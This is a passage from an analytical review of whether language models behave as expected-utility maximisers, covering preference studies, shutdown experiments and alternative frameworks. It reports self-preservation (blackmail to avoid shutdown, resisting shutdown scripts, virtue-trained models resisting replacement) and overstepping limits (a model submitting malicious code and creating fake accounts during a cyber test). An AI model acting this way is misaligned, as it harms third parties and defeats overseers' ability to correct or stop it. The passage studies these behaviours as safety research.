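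The larger the language model, the better such utilities predicted its choices. Mazeika and colleagues also sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for circular preferences, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random between each pair would have circular preferences in a quarter of these sets. The largest models had them in less than 1%.

Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility, even when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility they assigned to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election roughly matched the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

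Some of the fitted utilities look alarming. GPT-4o's implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although its answer to a direct question might contradict this. More capable models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring. But they were also more opposed to future changes in their own values. That fits Bostrom's prediction about goal preservation, although Mazeika and colleagues point out that disliking a described change is different from resisting one.

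GPT-4o's choices about money also suggest that a single utility function over dated rewards may not stay fixed. The curve r/(1 + kt), which psychologists use to describe how people value a reward r after a delay t, fitted these choices much better than a constant discount factor did. If k is 0.1 per month, an agent with this curve prefers $1,080 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, because they are worth about $470 and $455 now. If it applies the same curve again after twelve months, it will prefer the $1,000, because the $1,080 is then worth only about $982. An agent with a constant discount factor never reverses its choice in this way.

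Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign that a model's preferences are complete, but forced choices can reveal preferential gaps only if the researcher also improves one option slightly and asks again.

### Improving one option step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied the options in roughly this way. They took statements from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming seven-rung ladders. GPT-5.5 checked the order of the rungs, and 100 ladders passed. The researchers then paired every rung with 30 fixed statements outside the ladder and asked each model being tested to choose between them, 20 times per pair.

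As a statement improves, a model should never become less likely to choose it over the same alternative. If a model picks the fourth rung half the time but the fifth only 45% of the time, the whole seven-rung curve fails. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. The table shows the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without written reasoning before the answer.

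| Model | Curves in order, reasoning off | Curves in order, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made more difference than size within the GPT-5.4 family. The smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it, and the middle-sized model did best both with and without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, a small and much older model, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. These results count against the idea that preferences automatically become more consistent as models grow, though developers often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Reasoning doesn't always help either, since GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

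The average pass rate of 59.5% overstates how erratic the models are. Each curve has six steps, and one small dip at any step makes it fail. If each step independently had a 92% chance of going the right way, only about 61% of curves would pass. When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to compare two rungs of the same ladder directly, the models picked the better one 97% of the time. A statement's position on its ladder also helped predict choices that the researchers had left out of the fit. The lowest score, 10.1%, belongs to a base model that had not been trained as an assistant. Without it, the average is about 63%. The researchers read this model's probabilities directly, and these can show tiny dips that disappear when a model has to answer "A" or "B".

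The test is also lenient because a flat curve passes. A model that rejected all seven versions of a statement in favour of the same alternative would get full marks without responding to the improvements. Opus 4.6 had the best score and notably flat curves. In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised the share of curves in order but lowered the share with a statistically clear upward trend. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from firmer choices between the statement and the alternative, rather than from greater sensitivity to differences between the versions.

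Ajayi and colleagues interpret a dip as a circular preference. The model prefers the improved statement to the original and the original to the alternative, yet picks the alternative over the improved statement. But a model with a preferential gap between the ladder and the alternative could also produce the dip, because it would have no reason to choose consistently within the gap. The two cases would need different remedies, since a circular preference exposes an agent to the dean's offers, while a gap does not necessarily do so. Ajayi and colleagues also suggest that models are least consistent on topics where people disagree, such as religion and personal freedom. That is plausible, but the religion result comes from a single ladder and the personal freedom result from three.

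### Irrelevant options and borrowed fear

Financial choices give a cleaner test, because researchers can set the risks and returns exactly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between assets described only by their expected return and its standard deviation. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive, and when one asset was better on both measures, they chose it. Every model was risk-averse, but to different degrees, so models from different companies chose different portfolios from the same menu.

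The models were less stable when the researchers changed things that shouldn't matter. Moving an asset within the list could change how much a model favoured it. Adding a third asset that was plainly worse than one of the original two could change the strength of the model's preference between them. The order of preference usually stayed the same, so the instability mainly affected choices between assets close in value. This is a modest flaw in an adviser managing someone's savings, but a trader who knew about it could arrange each list to their own advantage.

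Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and, like Ajayi and colleagues, found that models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned first. With reasoning, the small model Qwen3-4B switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher. When a prompt told it to feel even mild fear, it never gambled. The prompt doesn't necessarily make the model less rational, since a model playing a fearful character may be satisfying its user's request very well, as the account of learned characters would predict. But a utility function fitted to the model's ordinary choices would predict its fearful ones badly.

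Developers can also change these preferences deliberately. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have a risk attitude they chose in advance, and its choices closely matched that target. The utilities measured in today's models are therefore weak evidence of the utilities later models will have. The experiment shows that training can produce consistent preferences, at least for a narrow kind of choice.

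### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

An agent that maximises expected utility acts to bring about its favourite outcome, as well as picking it from a list. Suppose extra effort would raise a writer's chance of winning a competition from 50% to 60% but lower the writer's utility by 0.5 units. If the prize is worth 10 units, the higher chance of winning adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit of expected utility, which is more than the 0.5 lost, so the writer should make the effort. If the prize is worth 1 unit, the higher chance adds only 0.1, so the writer should not.

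In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered prizes of this kind to seven language models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among outcomes such as saving people of various nationalities, saving animals or adopting certain policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition, and the model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Panels of three language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the prompts.

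| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, or "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful, or no outcome at all | 40.5% |

Offering a model an outcome it preferred did not reliably improve its work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Appeals to effort clearly helped in 25 of the 28, so the models could have written better and the judges could recognise better writing. A larger gap in utility between the two prizes didn't help, and models offered the chance to save 1,000 lives did no better than models with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change the result.

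A defender of the utility function could reply that the models didn't believe the sponsor was real. An agent that thinks a prize is fictional has no reason to work for it, however much it would want a real one. The harmful prizes did lower the quality of the work, so the models did not ignore the text about prizes. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, and a model could have learned to do worse work whenever harm is mentioned, without believing that the harm would follow. A test with consequences that the model could verify would be more conclusive.

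Even with this doubt, the experiment weakens the most worrying interpretation of GPT-4o's exchange rates. A ranking of lives by nationality would be dangerous in an agent that worked to bring about the outcomes it ranked highest, but the models did not do this in these tasks. The ranking could still matter when a model's whole job is to choose or advise. Zhou and Ackerman mention a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models, and they accept that later systems might work to satisfy their preferences.

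### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Another way to look for a utility function is to examine how models fail. A capable agent with the wrong goal should go wrong in much the same way each time it does a task, whereas a system with no stable goal might fail differently on every attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the difference by giving a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting its average error into two parts:

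Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error.

| Answers the model gives | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 85 or 105, equally often | 25 | 100 | 0.8 |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 1 |

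For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues apply the same idea to the probabilities a model gives to each answer. Their tasks included difficult science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about risky attitudes such as a wish to survive. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all now far behind the best models.

Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning a model did or the number of actions it took, for every task and leading model the researchers tested. Errors on easy questions were more consistent in larger Qwen3 models, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks learned the correct target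 more quickly than they learned to reach it reliably, so scatter made up more of their remaining error.

Averaging several attempts reduces the variance without affecting the bias. In the table's middle row, averaging four independent answers would cut the variance from 100 to 25 and error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. An agent that acts in the world often can't do this, because it can't take back an email or a payment and try again.

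Hägele and colleagues read their results as some evidence that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets absorbed in French poetry while the reactor melts down. They still worry about goals that developers train into a system by mistake. If a more capable model makes fewer errors of its own, flaws in the reward it learned from will cause a larger share of its failures.

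### Is scatter the coherence that matters?

An online critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the random share of a system's error doesn't measure how dangerous the system is. A system that almost never failed, but failed at random when it did, would have an error-incoherence close to 1, even though it might be extremely good at reaching its goals. A broken program that gave the same wrong answer to every question would score 0. Neither score shows whether the system's preferences satisfy the axioms, or whether it could carry out a plan over several months.

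One of the researchers replied to the critique and accepted much of it. The researcher said that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, that the study measured whether errors agree across separate attempts, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for AI safety. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". Errors within a single attempt could still be closely related even when separate attempts go wrong in different ways. For example, an agent might settle on a different strange aim at the start of each run and pursue it steadily until the run ended.

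The critique also questions whether bias in these experiments reveals a model's aim. A small network that stops short of the lowest point lacks the ability to continue, and isn't aiming for a different point. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question probably has a misconception, not a hidden aim. A system that concealed its aim during testing would show no bias, because it would give the answers its testers wanted.

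A commenter defended the study's relevance by arguing that if capable systems carried their skills into new situations but not their intended goals, they should fail consistently there, as the CoinRun agent did when it kept running to the end of the level. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against this kind of generalisation. This seems right, but the evidence is weak because most of the study's tasks had a clear correct answer and gave a model little opportunity to pursue anything else.

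Models reason for longer on harder questions, so their answers may be more scattered after long reasoning simply because they don't know the right one. Hägele and colleagues checked this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more scattered, although both kinds were about equally accurate. This removes much of the problem, but some questions may have only one answer that a short argument can support and several that a long one can. The scatter would then come from the questions rather than from instability in the model.

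The result for long tasks still gives anyone forecasting accidents a reason to expect that a model which goes wrong after hours of work will often do so in a way its operators haven't seen before. The remedy depends on the cause. Repeating an instruction just before an important decision should help if the model has lost track of it since reading it early on, but may make no difference if the model has the wrong aim.

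### Measuring pursuit of a goal

A direct measure of goal-directedness would avoid some of these problems. In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed one based on prediction. An observer assumes that a system is pursuing some utility function, with an unknown amount of noise, and measures how much better this assumption predicts the system's choices than assuming that it chooses at random. Suppose a robot at a fork takes the path to a coin 90% of the time. An observer who expects that rate predicts each choice better than one who treats both paths as equally likely, by about 0.53 bits on average. A robot that always went to the coin would score 1 bit, and one that went there half the time would score 0. As with any attempt to infer goals from behaviour, the score means little unless the observer restricts which utility functions are allowed.

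In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues measured how fully language models use their abilities towards a goal they are given. They tested each model on the separate parts of a task, such as gathering information and carrying out a plan, and calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it fully used these abilities. If a model's abilities imply a score of 80, random choices would score 0, and the model actually scores 60, it is 75% goal-directed on that task. Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness. Prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference.

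This measure distinguishes a model that can't do a task from one that doesn't fully try, which an ordinary benchmark score doesn't do. Developers have good reason to raise it, because a model that uses all its abilities is a better product. Higher scores would mean that models were closer to strongly optimising for the tasks people assign, but they wouldn't show that a model had an aim of its own that outlasted the task.

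### Resistance to shutdown, and how instructions changed it

The risk argument's best-known prediction is that goal-directed systems will avoid being switched off. Researchers have seen such behaviour in language models. In one test, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

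Thorstad examines a more extensive 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. The researchers asked thirteen models to solve a series of mathematics problems and to run a command each time they were ready for the next one. Partway through, the researchers told the model that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

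These models had an instruction to finish the problems but none to accept shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to accept shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when they explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but fell to 2% when they said that it took priority over any other instruction.

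Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then clarified the strengthened instructions further, telling three leading models to let the shutdown happen by continuing to run the command. Resistance disappeared entirely. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped, which was the reason for the shutdown.

This last result is hard to explain if the models wanted to survive. An agent that valued its own survival would have had more reason to resist once it learned it was about to be wiped. A model that was unsure which of two instructions mattered more would comply more as the instructions became clearer, as these models did. Omohundro's chess robot is different because it resists for the sake of the games it expects to win, however the operators phrase their request.

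Thorstad adds that the study involved one kind of task, with nothing harmful at stake, and that most of the remaining resistance came from a single model. He concludes that the results are far from showing that future systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe depended on it. That is fair, but the results are still relevant to ordinary use, because people often give incomplete instructions and several capable models treated a gap in their instructions as permission to keep going. A system can therefore be hard to stop at a bad moment even if it has no stable preference for survival.

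### An attack that the model itself called harmful

A more serious case arose by accident in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer systems. The model had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left its internet connection on, and it was running without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes it, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

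*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results.

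A utility function fitted to the model's answers would presumably have ranked harming a stranger well below failing a test, and so would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Ignoring those answers and assuming that Mythos 5 would do whatever got it the data would have predicted its behaviour more accurately. Its fake accounts were the kind of means to an end that Omohundro and Bostrom describe, although the end was only a short assigned task. The maximiser model may therefore be useful for predicting what a system will do within a task, even when no single utility function fits both that behaviour and what the system says about it afterwards.

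There are other possible explanations. The task may have activated habits from training in which only getting the data counted, while a direct question activated other habits. Or the model might have partly believed its own claim that nobody was real. These possibilities matter for later systems, because a drive that appears only during certain tasks is easier to miss in an interview and perhaps easier to train away. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it thinks the situation is simulated. Otherwise a model could excuse any attack by saying it thought the victim was fictional. Mythos 5 reached that conclusion on poor grounds when its victim was real.

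## Frameworks proposed in place of expected utility

No single utility function seems to fit both what Mythos 5 did and what it said about its actions. One response is to weaken another assumption of the expected-utility model. A more radical response is to predict AI systems' behaviour from the norms they follow, their predictions or their character, instead of starting from preferences.

To compare these proposals, suppose an assistant program has translated 60 pages of a 100-page manual that its user wants by tonight when it reads that its operators will switch it off at three o'clock. If it lets this happen, it won't finish. If it asks for more time, it has a 50% chance of finishing. If it disables the shutdown script, it has a 90% chance. A maximiser that cares only about finishing disables the script. A replacement for that model has to make its own prediction about the assistant, fit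 how real assistants behave, and show which dangers and guarantees still follow.

### Norms instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise what they call the preferentist approach. This approach assumes that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that expected utility is the standard of rationality, and that an AI is aligned when it satisfies the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many.

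Their first complaint is that this describes people badly. A preference records that someone favours one option over another, but not why. Suppose a woman must choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better overall, but a utility function would have to rank them anyway. If she stays, her choice alone reveals little about what she would do if offered a third country. Someone who knew she had stayed for free speech could make a better guess.

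Adding random noise to the utility function doesn't solve this, because people's mistakes follow patterns, such as weighing losses more heavily than equal gains. Behaviour alone can't establish what the mistakes are, either. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that even favouring simple explanations can't rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to thwart their own preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options separately by each of her values, weighs the values against each other as far as the situation allows, and then acts on a ranking that may still be incomplete.

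Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add two objections to those from Thornley, Petersen and Bales against expected utility as a standard of rationality. First, for many utility functions, no efficient procedure produces choices that satisfy the axioms, so an agent may have to choose between being coherent and doing even roughly well by its original goals. Second, the theory requires only that preferences be consistent with one another, so an assistant that consistently prefers blackmailing its operators to leaving a manual unfinished can meet the standard.

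Preferences are also an awkward target for AI because they change, sometimes through reflection and sometimes through addiction or manipulation. An AI that aimed to satisfy people's preferences could change them to make them easier to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each system be aligned with norms that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people it affects. A good general assistant doesn't assume it knows what its user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, respects the values behind a request and refuses to harm others. Developers already do something like this, because the people who compare a model's answers during training usually judge how helpful or harmless each answer is rather than how much they personally like it.

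This ideal gives no clear prediction for the translating assistant. A good assistant finishes its work but also stops when the people in charge tell it to, so either action fits the role until someone ranks these norms. Real models have behaved rather like this, since o3 and GPT-5 nearly always accepted shutdown in Schlatter's tests once their instructions covered it. Mythos 5 is harder for the role account to explain, because it could state the relevant norm and still break it.

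Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come closest to a safety guarantee when they return to preferences. Suppose a general assistant receives a reward R that depends on the state of the world s and the current context c, such as the instruction it is following, and maximises

Σ R(sₜ, cₜ)

Being off is then a context in which the assistant earns no points. If each page earns 1 point, the assistant loses 40 points by stopping at three o'clock. It also has a reason to talk its user into giving it easier instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore extend Thornley's proposal from the length of a run to its whole schedule of contexts. The assistant would have complete preferences between histories with the same schedule and none between histories with different schedules. It would translate as well as it could until three o'clock without favouring a later shutdown. Like Thornley's agent, it would need further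 conditions to stop it from giving something up to change the schedule, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it is unclear how to build such agents at scale. This part of their proposal revises the expected-utility model. Their role norms depart from the model much further, and they offer no comparable result for them.

### Agents as predictors

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes an agent as something that keeps its surprise low. The surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of the probability the agent gave it, so unlikely observations are more surprising. Levine compares this account with the utility maximiser.

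The agent can't see the state of the world, z, directly. When it makes an observation x, it forms a belief q about z by minimising the variational free energy

F(q, x) = KL(q ‖ p(z | x)) − log p(x)

The first term is the distance between the agent's belief and the exact answer from Bayes's rule, p(z | x). The second is the surprise of the observation, which does not depend on the belief. Minimising F therefore selects the belief closest to the exact answer from the limited family of simple beliefs that the agent considers. An equivalent form of F lets the agent compare these beliefs without working out the exact answer, which would usually take too much computation.

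To act, the agent also needs a goal distribution g, which gives high probability to the observations it would like to receive. It looks for a policy π with a low expected free energy:

G(π) = Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ)

The first sum measures how surprising the agent expects its future observations to be, relative to its goal. The second measures how much it expects to learn about the world from them. An animal whose goal distribution strongly favours a body temperature of 37°C finds being cold surprising, so it acts to get warm, in Levine's example by putting on a coat.

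Suppose the translating assistant's goal distribution assigns probability 0.99 to seeing a finished manual and 0.01 to an unfinished one. With natural logarithms, the surprises are about 0.01 and 4.61. Letting the shutdown happen has an expected surprise of 4.61, asking for more time 2.31, and disabling the script 0.47. If the information term is left out, the assistant disables the script, as the maximiser did, because that action has the lowest expected surprise.

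Levine shows that if we set the utility of a history to Σ log g(xₜ), minimising the first sum is the same as maximising expected utility. We can turn any bounded utility function over observations into a goal distribution this way. To that extent the predictor is a rewriting of the maximiser, and we can't use it to predict anything about shutdown until someone specifies g.

The information term makes the predictor value information directly, whereas a maximiser values it only if it might lead to a better choice. An observation that will reveal which of two states the world is in gives no information to an agent that is already sure of the answer, whichever answer that is, but gives one bit to an agent that thinks the two equally likely. Expected utility would require the even gamble to be worth the average of the two certain cases, which is zero. So the predictor violates the independence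 axiom, unless we count its beliefs as part of the outcome.

The assistant might therefore ask its operators why they want to stop it, even if no answer would change what it did. If it thought two reasons equally likely, a clear answer would be worth about 0.69 on the scale above. That lowers the score for asking from 2.31 to 1.61, still well above the 0.47 for disabling the script. The same term gives the assistant another reason to stay on, because it can't learn anything while it is off.

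Without a goal distribution and an information term, the theory describes an agent that only wants its predictions to come true. Such an agent would look for a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens, and an assistant built this way would meet its aim equally well by being switched off. The standard fix is to add both terms, but they give the agent things to achieve and discover, and therefore reasons to avoid shutdown.

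The theory only partly fits language models. The first stage of their training lowers their average surprise at human text, which resembles the theory's account of perception. But a model can predict the next word well without choosing words to bring about a preferred future, and later training usually relies on rewards.

### Virtues, practices and rules

The online essay *Aligning to Virtues* compares four things developers could aim for. An AI that pursues outcomes has a reason to take power from people who disagree with it. An AI that follows fixed rules is safer but rigid, and an action that is harmless when one AI does it may be harmful when a million do. An obedient AI will help its users harm others. The essay argues for virtues such as integrity and kindness, which adapt to the situation. For example, a rule against lying permits misleading statements, whereas an honest person tries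 to make sure others understand correctly. Similarly, a rule against disabling the shutdown script would still let the translating assistant copy itself to another computer.

The essay concedes that virtues leave an AI more freedom, which makes it harder to tell whether training has worked. A commenter adds that words like "duty" leave open the main question, which is who or what the duty is owed to. The assistant has this problem at three o'clock, when its duties to the user and to the operators conflict.

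A virtuous AI might seek power, since more power would give it more opportunities to be virtuous. Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient, responds that rational people align their actions with practices rather than directing them at final goals. In mathematics, for example, good work tends to lead to more good work, and mathematicians promote their subject mainly by doing it well, which excludes bribery and threats. Grietzer calls this "promote x x-ingly", and moral virtues have the same structure. Someone who cares about kindness wants more of it in the future but will promote it only by kind means.

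Grietzer turns this into a decision rule that adds two capped scores. The first measures how well the action itself displays the virtue. The second, which has a smaller maximum, measures how much of the virtue the agent expects to display later. Suppose the translating assistant can score up to 10 for its present action and up to 3 for the future, with the future score proportional to its chance of staying on. The table applies the rule to honesty and to corrigibility, which is a willingness to accept correction, including shutdown.

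| What the assistant does | Honesty | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at three o'clock | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Asks for more time | 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 | 9 + 1.5 = 10.5 |
| Disables the script secretly | 2 + 2.7 = 4.7 | 0 + 2.7 = 2.7 |
| Disables the script and says so | 10 + 2.7 = 12.7 | 0 + 2.7 = 2.7 |

Honesty and corrigibility both rule out secret sabotage. But the honest assistant disables the script and says so, while the corrigible one asks for more time and would accept a refusal. So the framework makes predictions, which depend on the virtue the developers chose and on how the assistant scores each action. Grietzer recommends treating corrigibility as a virtue because an AI that wanted to maximise its own lifetime corrigibility might seize power to stop anyone from making it less corrigible.

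The scoring is the weak point. Grietzer asks whether an AI mathematician would be doing mathematics if it opened a programming tool, searched for new papers or took over the Earth's computers for a proof. Grietzer thinks mathematics probably has natural boundaries that exclude the takeover, and calls the prospects "good, but not simple". A survey, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), reports that researchers find virtue ethics very difficult to implement. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a separate objective for each virtue, so that a single reward doesn't hide conflicts between them.

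Another approach is to specify each behaviour directly. A commenter in *Is there instrumental convergence for virtues* suggests programming a loyal friend by listing the situations such a friend might face and writing code for each. Such a program has no general drive towards power because it can't work out new means to an end. For the same reason, it can't handle a situation that nobody listed. The commenter doubts that there is any general virtue-based method for turning intelligence into action.

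The best evidence on how virtuous models treat their own replacement comes from *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026). The researchers trained language models on answers revised to fit one of three sets of principles, written for a virtuous agent, a subordinate agent or a generic helpful and harmless one. They then gave the models 240 scenarios in which staff emails reported a decision that affected the model, such as a plan to replace it with a better one. The virtuous models acted against the decision significantly more often than the subordinate ones. But the subordinate models were less safe when users asked for help with weapons, crime or misinformation.

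The measure of resistance is broad enough to include asking the staff to reconsider as well as blackmail, so the corrigible assistant in the table would count as resisting when it asked for more time. The result also depends on which virtues the model is trained on. The principles of Del Pinal and colleagues stress autonomy, dignity and self-worth. A similar set in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), also drawn from Aristotle, has an article headed "Deliberate Choice Rather Than Obedience". Models trained on such principles don't test Grietzer's proposal to make corrigibility itself a virtue, but they do show that calling a model's character virtuous tells us little about whether it will resist shutdown. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that whatever lets an AI have stable virtues would also let it have stable vices, including excessive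 self-preservation.

### Danger without a utility function

Some people who reject the expected-utility model still think AI could destroy humanity's future. On their view, the danger comes from systems that plan towards goals, and from competition that favours systems good at gaining power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument has this form. As Thorstad restates it, it predicts that by 2070:

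- It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and can act as agents.
- There will be strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
- Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
- The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

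None of these premises refers to complete preferences or a utility function. The translating assistant will disable its shutdown script if it notices that being off would prevent it from finishing, knows how to disable the script, and has nothing stopping it. This account describes current agents better than a fitted utility function does. The first two premises also look better supported than when Carlsmith first published the argument in 2021, since companies already sell agents that complete long tasks.

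The model, however, predicts the direction of the assistant's behaviour but not its strength. Expected utility determines exactly how far the assistant would go, because it compares the value of finishing with the value of everything lost along the way. A planner with no such numbers might disable a script and still refuse to hurt anyone. Thorstad raises this objection to the third and fourth premises. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A system would accept the disempowerment of humanity only if it cared far too little about that outcome, or cared about something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad also notes that many arguments for such behaviour still assume that agents optimise their goals, often in much the way expected utility describes. With Carlsmith's premises, the argument therefore no longer depends on the axioms,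 but its supporters still have to show how extreme a planner's aims would be.

Bales takes a different middle position. He doubts that any single model of advanced AI is the true one, and would use expected utility alongside looser ideas of goal-directedness, game theory and the predictive account of the mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list further approaches based on how developers train a system, what will succeed in markets or the limits of computation. For the translating assistant, an analyst could use game theory to study how its operators would respond if they caught it tampering, examine its training to see whether it had earned rewards for getting round obstacles, or use economics to assess whether customers prefer assistants that always finish their tasks.

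Using several models helps to cover what each one misses, but it also makes behaviour too easy to explain after the fact, because one of them will usually fit whatever the assistant does. Several models are useful for prediction only if people say beforehand which one they trust in which situation. Experiments can then help to choose between them. For example, Rajamanoharan and Nanda's shutdown tests pointed to unclear instructions, rather than a desire to survive, as the explanation for resistance to shutdown.

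### Does optimisation come back under another name?

Defenders of expected utility can answer that its proposed replacements still rely on it in some form. The predictor's goal distribution, in logarithmic form, is a utility function. Grietzer's rule adds two utility functions. According to a note to the essay in The Gradient, expected-utility maximisation can still describe this kind of reasoning, though with an unnatural-looking function. Real systems often acquire even the norms of a good assistant through training that maximises a score.

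This is true as a point about notation but shows little, since Shah's recipe can describe any behaviour as maximising something. The risk argument depends on a utility function in which enough later success can outweigh anything the agent does now, and Grietzer's function isn't like that. With the limits in the table, the assistant would give up at most 3 points of present corrigibility, however much it expected to gain by staying on. The chess robot's reasoning therefore no longer applies to it, even if we call it a maximiser.

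The reply is much stronger when it concerns competence. Any system that finishes difficult work has to find ways to do it, and some of the most effective will be ones that a good assistant would refuse to use. A commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* doubts that an AI committed to playing fair could win against one that does whatever works. Grietzer partly anticipates this by requiring that virtuous means be roughly as effective as any others in ordinary circumstances. Where they aren't, training can undo the virtue. If developers reward finished manuals, and assistants that disable their shutdown scripts finish more of them, training will favour those assistants whatever principles they can recite. To prevent this, developers would have to score how the assistant did the work as well as whether it finished, which they can do only if they can see and recognise what it did.
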